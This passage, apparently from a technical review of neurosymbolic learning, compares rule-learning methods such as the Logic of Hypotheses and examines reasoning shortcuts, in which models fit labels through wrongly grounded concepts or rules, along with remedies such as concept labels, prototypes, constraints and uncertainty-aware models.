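The fairest comparison is between the Logic of Hypotheses and the rules extracted from the perceptron of Wang and colleagues, because both are ordinary logical formulas. In the reported scores, which are rounded to two decimal places, the Logic of Hypotheses was ahead on five datasets, tied on four and behind on three, including tic-tac-toe by 0.01. This is a small advantage at best, although Bizzaro and Daniele describe their scores as consistently better except on chess and letters.

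Nearly all of the neural network's lead over the Logic of Hypotheses in average score comes from chess, letters and Connect-4. On the other nine datasets, both methods average 0.91, and only the Logic of Hypotheses provides rules that a person can read. Bizzaro and Daniele suspect that their way of handling many classes is not ideal.

The results for rule length were also mixed. Bizzaro and Daniele restricted both rule learners to an OR of ANDs on seven two-class datasets. The perceptron's rules were shorter on five of them, but on bank marketing it needed 119 ANDs on average, while the Logic of Hypotheses needed 14. For tic-tac-toe, eight ANDs of three literals are enough. The perceptron's rules averaged exactly that size, while the Logic of Hypotheses averaged 12 ANDs.

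### Visual Tic-Tac-Toe

The second test also required the model to learn its concepts. Each example is the final board of a game, in which a handwritten 0 stands for X, a handwritten 1 for O and a handwritten 2 for an empty square. The only label is whether X has won. The image network has three outputs for each square, and nothing specifies in advance what they should mean.

Bizzaro and Daniele trained each model 30 times. After training, they named each output after the digits that activated it and evaluated the extracted rules separately from the images.

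| Model | F1 from images | F1 of the extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.91 | none |
| Logic gate network | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Perceptron, OR of ANDs | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Perceptron, AND of ORs | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Logic of Hypotheses, OR of ANDs | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Logic of Hypotheses, AND of ORs | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The rules score higher than the full model because a misread digit can no longer cause an error. Some of the lower averages come from runs that failed completely. The neural network got stuck on the more common answer in two runs, and the perceptron with an OR of ANDs did so in four. The logic gate network was accurate, but discretising it produced rules that were nearly useless.

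The Logic of Hypotheses with an OR of ANDs found the exact rule, which lists the eight lines that X can complete, in four of its 30 runs. A formula can also score highly without describing how X wins. The perceptron's best AND of ORs scored 0.98 but doesn't mention X. Eight of its ten clauses require that O has not completed a line, with one clause for each of the eight lines. This usually gives the right answer because a finished game nearly always has a winner. The other two clauses each rule out only one drawn board, so the formula still classifies 14 of the 16 possible draws as wins for X.

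These results support the Logic of Hypotheses as a way to learn rules from scratch, including rules about images. They don't test partial knowledge, since the model received none. It would have been easy to give the model some of the eight winning lines and see whether it learned the others faster. The evidence for learning with partial knowledge comes only from the wildfire task and the small problems with ten propositions. All of these are artificial, and each has a correct rule that the model could express. Bizzaro and Daniele partly concede these limits, saying that future tests should use larger datasets and more partial knowledge.

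### Independent tests

The closest independent test varies the number of rules in much finer steps. *NeSySpec* (Basciano, Antenori and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks published aircraft specifications for errors. It uses 12 physical constraints, such as one relating an aircraft's range to its other specifications, and learns from real records how much deviation from each to allow. The researchers introduced errors by editing correct records of 107 aircraft types, then retrained the system with different subsets of the constraints.

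The score is the probability that the system ranks an altered record as more suspicious than a correct one. It rose from 0.535 with one constraint, barely better than guessing, to 0.723 with all 12. Each additional constraint tended to help less than the one before. The score depended on coverage, rising in proportion to the share of edits that changed a value used by at least one constraint. Removing a single constraint from the full set never improved detection. About a third of the edits broke none of the constraints, which limited how high the score could go.

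An ordinary neural network that received the deviations from the same constraints improved almost as much, from 0.540 to 0.706, so the benefit came mostly from the physical knowledge and hardly at all from the model's logical form. The system learns only the tolerances of the constraints it has and can't relearn one that the researchers remove. The experiment therefore measures the value of given rules but not whether a learner can learn the missing ones.

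Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, varied how correct the rules were and how much data there was. Their two tasks were predicting from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 and finding splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that a cell keeps and those it removes when making a protein.

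| Training data | Rules | Accuracy, census | Accuracy, DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the dataset | None | 85.52% | 94.37% |
| 70% | Correct | 85.85% | 94.65% |
| 70% | Wrong | 84.13% | 92.42% |
| 30% | None | 83.62% | 91.62% |
| 30% | Correct | 85.07% | 93.04% |

Correct rules improved performance by about 1.4 percentage points with the smaller training set but only 0.3 with the larger one. With the larger set, wrong rules lowered performance by 1.4 points on the census task and almost 2 on the DNA task. This supports letting a learner reject rules. However, Garouani and colleagues did not test wrong rules with little data, where the damage would probably be greatest. The census rules also came from a decision tree trained on the data, so they contained no outside expertise. The researchers also set out to study incomplete rules, but no reported condition varies the number of rules the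 network receives.

*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses incomplete rules in tasks where an agent learns by trial and error. The rules come from small versions of each task. For example, one rule from a grid with one key and one door is to pick up a key that matches the door's colour. In larger grids, the agent is more likely to try the actions the rules recommend. If there are five possible actions and the rules recommend one, the agent tries it half the time when exploring, instead of a fifth of the time. The rules influence the agent less as training continues.

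With one key in an 8 × 8 grid, the rules made little difference. With two or four keys, the agent with rules earned, on average, more than twice the reward of the same learning algorithm without them. On 16 × 16 grids, it was the only one of the three methods tested to reach an acceptable reward. This is good evidence that incomplete rules can help with harder tasks. But the experiment compares giving some rules with giving none, and the network learns the missing behaviour without expressing it as rules.

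Two other papers from 2025 come close to addressing the question. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* tests a network that starts from given rules and can revise them during training. The network had the best results on five of seven datasets. On some datasets, a similar network without rules did about as well because it could learn the same knowledge from the examples. *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction* tests abductive learning with incomplete rule bases, but it measures success in that test by the number of new rules the system generates, which doesn't show whether those rules improve the system's answers.

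A better test would start with a task whose full rule is known, give the learner a growing share of the rule's clauses, and check both its accuracy and whether it recovers the missing clauses. It would also vary the amount of data, because the benefit of given rules depends so much on it. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) introduces NeSySy, a tool that generates problems with adjustable logical complexity and different numbers of valid solutions. Researchers could use it to repeat the test on many rules instead of one wildfire formula.

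## When concepts and rules are learned together

A good test of a model with partly given logic also has to check the learned concepts, because the model can predict every label correctly with wrong concepts, wrong rules or both. More data of the same kind will not correct such a model. The number of such wrong solutions depends on the rule, which combinations of concepts occur in the training data, and how much of the logic was given.

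### Wrong concepts under correct rules

Suppose a model sees two handwritten digits and has to predict whether their sum is odd. People supply the rule for adding the digits and checking the sum, and the network learns to recognize the digits using only the "odd" or "even" labels. A network that reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 would read a 3 and an 8 as 1 and 0, which also have an odd sum. This reading gives the correct label for all 100 pairs of digits, so the training loss is as low as it would be if the network recognized the digits correctly.

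Such a solution is called a reasoning shortcut because it predicts the labels correctly through concepts with the wrong meaning. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) analysed these shortcuts for models with fixed rules. They cause harm when someone reuses the concepts. For example, the parity network would add 3 and 8 and get 1. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a car classifies both pedestrians and red lights as "red light" and stops correctly for either. If its developers later add a rule that it may proceed in an emergency when there is no pedestrian, it could drive at a person.

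Shortcuts can be counted with a concept map α, which turns the true concepts *g* into the ones the network reports. In the parity example, α turns 8 into 0. If β* is the correct inference layer, the number of shortcuts is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\bigl\{\beta^{*}(\alpha(g)) = \beta^{*}(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\bigr\} - 1$$

The expression in braces counts as 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of concept maps that fit all the labels. Subtracting the final 1 excludes the correct map.

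If the only digits are 0 to 3 and the network reads both images in the same way, a map fits the labels when it keeps the parity of every digit or reverses the parity of every digit. In each case, every digit has two possible readings, so 2⁴ = 16 maps keep the parities and another 16 reverse them. Of these 32 maps, 31 are shortcuts. With all ten digits, there are about 20 million shortcuts.

Ordinary addition has none, because two equal digits give a different sum for every digit.

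### Joint reasoning shortcuts

If the model also learns its rules, a solution is a pair: a concept map α and an inference layer β. The pair fits the data if β(α(*g*)) equals the correct label for every *g* in the training data. It doesn't have to match the true concepts and rules symbol for symbol. A model could use "symbol 7" for images of a 3, for instance, as long as its rules treat symbol 7 as a 3. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept any pair of this form:

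$$\alpha(g) = \psi(P_\pi(g)) \qquad \beta(c) = \beta^{*}\bigl(P_\pi^{-1}(\psi^{-1}(c))\bigr)$$

Here *P*<sub>π</sub> reorders the concepts, ψ renames the values of each one, and β undoes both changes before applying the correct rule. Such a pair is said to have the intended semantics. A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair that fits the training data perfectly but lacks the intended semantics.

One of their examples uses parity again, but the training data contain no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. The model can read each digit as its parity (0 for even, 1 for odd) and subtract the second from the first. Odd minus even gives 1, and the other two kinds of pair give 0, so every training label is correct. For the missing kind, the model calculates 0 − 1 = −1, which is wrong. Both parts of this solution are simpler than the correct ones.

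The counting formula now runs over pairs:

$$\sum_{(\alpha,\beta)} \mathbb{1}\bigl\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^{*}(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\bigr\} - C$$

*C* is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. For two true-or-false concepts it is 8, because the concepts can swap places and each can exchange its two values. Bortolotti and colleagues estimated the counts for parity with a program that treats each shortcut as a solution of a logical formula:

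| Digits | Rule given | Rule learned | Rule learned, ignoring unused entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 0 to 3 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 0 to 4 | 370 | 116 million | 1,400 |
| 0 to 7 | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

In the main text of their paper, they report 64 shortcuts with the rule and about 100,000 without it for the digits 0 to 4. Counting by hand shows that these figures are actually for the digits 0 to 3, and that the 64 include the correct solution. 64 is also twice the 32 maps counted above, which is consistent with the model being allowed to swap the two images.

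Most of the gap between 63 and 111,000 has no effect on predictions. With four digits, the learned rule is a table of 16 entries. If the network uses one symbol for 0 and 2 and another for 1 and 3, it only ever looks up four of them. The other 12 can hold any value, so 2¹² = 4,096 different tables fit this one way of reading the digits. If tables that differ only in unused entries count as the same, learning the rule roughly doubles the number of shortcuts for four digits and multiplies it by 16 for eight.

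### When labels are enough

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended semantics. They call this identifiability. The main condition is that the count of joint shortcuts is zero. The theorem also needs three assumptions:

1. Each input determines its true concepts, so no image could equally well be a 4 or a 9.
2. The true concepts determine the label.
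3. The inference layer gains nothing from indecision. If two readings lead to different labels, a mixture of them must not make the model more confident in any label than a definite reading would.

The count covers only models that give each combination of true concepts one definite reading. The third assumption extends the result to models that spread their probability over several readings. If only one reading gives the right label for every training input, mixing in any other lowers the model's confidence in the right label for at least one input, so the mixture can't fit the data perfectly.

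Digit addition meets the main condition if the network reads each digit separately. Two 3s add up to 6 and two 5s to 10, so 3 and 5 can't share a symbol. The same is true of any other two digits, so every digit has its own symbol and the labels determine every entry in the table. If the labels give only the parity of the sum, replacing a 3 with a 5 never changes the label, so the network can use one symbol for both digits.

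The theorem assumes a perfect fit, which real training only approximates. It also does not cover combinations of concepts missing from the training data, unless the remaining combinations already determine the rule.

### Addition, parity and Clevr

Bortolotti and colleagues tested these predictions on addition, parity and a version of CLEVR. In the CLEVR task, a model sorts pictures of two to four objects into three classes. For example, one class requires a large cube and a large cylinder. They gave the models no concept labels. After training, they matched the learned symbols to the true concepts as well as possible and scored the learned rules on the true concepts. The table gives average F1 scores over five runs.

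| Task | Model | Labels | Concepts | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | given |
| | Concept bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Parity | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | given |
| | Concept bottleneck model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| CLEVR | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | given |
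| | Concept bottleneck model | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| | Deep Symbolic Learning, probabilistic version | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

A concept bottleneck model predicts the label from its concepts through a simple layer of weights. On addition, this model and Deep Symbolic Learning recovered both the digits and the rule. On the other two tasks, the models predicted most labels correctly, but their concepts were poor and their rules failed when applied to the true concepts. Guessing would score about 0.5 on parity.

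Deep Symbolic Learning's concept score on parity was 0.07, the score a model would get if it used one symbol for all even digits and another for all odd ones. Even with the best matching of symbols to digits, such a model is right about only two of the ten digits. This is consistent with Deep Symbolic Learning using, on average, only about two of its ten symbols. Renaming the symbols after training can't fix this, because the model no longer distinguishes a 6 from an 8.

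Even the good result on addition depended on a term in the bottleneck model's loss that rewards varied concept predictions. Without that term, the label score stayed at 0.98, but the concept score dropped to 0.74 and the rule score to 0.37. So even when the count of joint shortcuts is zero, a model can fit the labels almost perfectly and still get many concepts and rules wrong.

The researchers also trained the bottleneck model on the parity data without even-odd pairs and tested it on those pairs. They varied two kinds of extra supervision: labels for the digits, and examples that give the inference layer the true digits with the correct answer.

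| Digit labels | Rule examples | Label score, familiar pairs | Label score, even-odd pairs | Rule score, even-odd pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| None | All | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| All | None | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| All | All | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Without digit labels, the model was wrong on nearly every even-odd pair, as expected if it had learned the subtraction shortcut. Digit labels alone were not enough, because even perfect digit recognition provides no evidence about combinations missing from the training data. Only full supervision of both parts gave good predictions, but the rule score still varied widely between runs.

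### What changes when people give part of the rules

Bortolotti and colleagues count shortcuts when the rules are either completely given or completely learned, and they leave ways of constraining the inference layer to future work. But their formula extends easily to partly given rules by restricting the sum to inference layers that agree with the given rules.

If the given part of the rules is correct, the sum still includes the correct inference layer and every wrong concept map that fits it. Partial rules therefore cannot remove a shortcut that would survive the complete rule. For parity, this means that correct rules about odd and even sums, however complete, cannot make a network distinguish a 3 from a 5.

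In a simplified driving task, for example, the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and all four combinations of the two occur in the training data. One network predicts both concepts from the whole image, so it can map each of the four situations to any of four predictions. An inference layer assigns "stop" or "go" to each prediction, so there are 16 possible layers.

| What people give | Possible layers | Pairs that fit every label | Correct up to renaming |
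|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 216 | 8 |
| "A red light means stop" | 4 | 70 | 4 |
| The whole rule | 1 | 27 | 2 |

With the whole rule, for example, the clear road must get the reading "no pedestrian, no red light", and each of the three other situations can get any of the three readings that mean "stop", which gives 3³ = 27 pairs. The partial rule leaves 70 pairs, about a third of those that fit when nothing is given, and most of the 70 are wrong.

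A given rule also attaches names to concepts, so renaming is no longer always harmless. Of the four pairs in the middle row that are correct up to renaming, two use "red light" to mean a pedestrian. Similarly, ∂ILP misread each digit *n* as 9 − *n* and used "successor" to define "predecessor". The learned rule was false for the real digits because Evans and Grefenstette had supplied "successor" with its usual meaning. The reversal would have been a valid renaming if the digits had no fixed names.

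How much a partial rule helps depends on whether it covers something the data leave open. For example, suppose a network learns whether the sum of two digits, each 0 or 1, is even or odd, from data that omit the pair "0 and 1" in that order. The network must use different symbols for the two digits, because two 1s have an even sum and "1 and 0" has an odd one. It can still assign the two symbols in either of two ways and give either answer for the missing pair, so four solutions fit the data. The two that give the wrong answer for that pair are joint shortcuts. Adding the rule "the order of the digits doesn't matter" removes both shortcuts, while adding "two 0s have an even sum" removes neither, since the data already imply it.

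These counts show which mistakes are possible, not how likely they are. In the wildfire problem, forest alone counts as fuel, so when an image shows forest, the risk label doesn't depend on whether it also shows dry vegetation. A network could be wrong about dry vegetation in every forest image and still predict the risk label just as accurately. Yet Bizzaro and Daniele's network learned to recognise both when it had the correct rule, perhaps because it learned to recognise dry vegetation from the images without forest and could then do so in all of them.

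The closest general result concerns rules that are unknown rather than partly known. In *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (2023), Wang, Tsamoura and Roth prove that a single classifier can be learnable even if the learner doesn't know the function that maps the hidden labels to the observed one. Marconato and colleagues write that a statistical theory of joint shortcuts is still missing, so nobody can yet say how many fewer examples a learner would need in this setting if part of the rule were given.

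### Labelling some of the concepts

*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken et al., 2025) describes concept labels as the most reliable remedy, though a costly one. If a network reads a whole image at once, labels for some combinations of concepts may not be enough, because the network can fit those combinations and still misread the others. Labels go further if the network processes each object separately, because a single object labelled 3 helps with every pair that contains a 3.

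When a model learns the rules as well as the concepts, concept labels improve the rules but don't guarantee that they are correct. If two concepts nearly always occur together, the inference layer can use either one. Developers can at least stop the rules from distorting the concepts by training the concepts first. Tiwari and colleagues trained a network with concept labels for 15% of the images and then froze it. It was 97.4% accurate on size but only 78.7% on colour. The rule learner Popper then used the network's predictions to learn three kinds of rule, such as "there is a blue sphere and a yellow cube", with a perfect F1 score. Good concepts alone were not enough, since three other reasoning methods did poorly on these rules even with the true concepts.

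Prototypes need far fewer labels. A prototype is the average of the network's internal representations of a few labelled examples, and the network assigns each new image to the concept with the nearest prototype. Marconato and colleagues report that when the rules are given and the concepts form separate clusters, one labelled example per concept is guaranteed to reduce the number of shortcuts as much as labelling every concept would. Prototypes prevented all shortcuts on digit, Kandinsky and CLEVR tasks, but not on real driving images, where full concept labels also failed. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) continues work on the idea and gives the example of a network that reads every pair of digits that sum to 10 as 8 and 2.

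### Adding tasks or constraints

Training on several tasks that share concepts in effect joins their rules with AND. Whether this rules out a shortcut depends on the tasks. Suppose the training data contain only "4 and 5", with the sum 9, and "3 and 2", with the sum 5. Marconato and colleagues show that adding a second label for whether the first digit is larger still allows a shortcut in which the model reads the pairs as "3 and 6" and "4 and 1". A label for the product would rule this out, because 4 × 5 is 20 and 3 × 6 is 18. They write that training on several tasks helps somewhat against joint shortcuts but is not enough.

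Developers can also add constraints to the rules themselves. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study when a set of constraints allows only one concept map. If swapping two concept values turns one valid map into another, the constraints are too weak. They can still be too weak when no such swap exists, because two valid maps can differ by more than one swap. Their repair algorithm adds constraints until only the intended map is left, which takes at most one round per wrong map.

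Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, and deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method solves either problem efficiently in general. An expert also has to know constraints that are true and useful. Marconato and colleagues point out that adding a constraint to the rule of addition would change what addition means.

### Training without extra labels

Less demanding remedies change the training loss. Contrastive training pushes the network to assign the same concepts to slightly altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images. Other methods require the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts, or reward it for using all concepts about equally often.

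Bortolotti and colleagues added these methods to models that learn their own rules. On parity, neither the concept scores nor the rule scores improved, even with all three methods together. Contrastive training did stop the models from using one symbol for several digits, which is useful, but a model can use a separate symbol for each of the ten digits and still match the symbols to the wrong digits.

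### Models that report their uncertainty

If the data don't determine what a concept means, a model's probabilities can at least reflect the uncertainty. This is difficult for most neurosymbolic models because they treat concepts as independent. Suppose two coins have the label "different", so either the first shows heads and the second tails, or the reverse. The model should give each possibility a probability of 0.5. A model that treats the coins as independent gives each coin a 0.5 chance of heads, so it assigns a probability of 0.25 to two heads, which contradicts the label. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that most inference layers have this problem.

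BEARS avoids it by training several concept extractors to make different predictions wherever the labels allow, then averaging those predictions. NeSyDM uses a single diffusion model, which fills in the concepts step by step and can represent dependencies between them. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) presents a simpler method for given rules, which averages one ordinary model's predictions over all the ways of exchanging concepts that leave every label unchanged.

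In the main test, the network receives an image of a digit from 0 to 5. The digits 1 and 2 share a label, 3, 4 and 5 share another, and 0 has its own. If the model gives an image probabilities of 0.90 for 4, 0.06 for 3 and 0.04 for 5, averaging changes each to one third. The total for the three digits remains 1, so the predicted label doesn't change. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy for the digits that the labels can't separate.

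| Method | Passes through the training data | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 4 | 0.588 |
| BEARS, five extractors | 20 | 0.102 |
| NeSyDM | 40 | 0.021 |
| Averaging over exchanges | 4 | 0.013 |

Averaging had an advantage because Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf gave it the exact list of exchanges that leave every label unchanged, while BEARS and NeSyDM had to identify the ambiguity during training. That list comes from the complete rule. If people give only part of the rule, the list depends on the part that the model still has to learn.

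Bortolotti and colleagues adapted BEARS to learned rules. On parity, the concept score rose from 0.07 to 0.30, but the rule score fell from 0.50 to 0.36. On addition, which had no ambiguity to report, the label score fell from 0.91 to 0.76. All the extractors in this version share one learned table of rules, so their disagreement can reveal uncertainty about the concepts but not about the rules.
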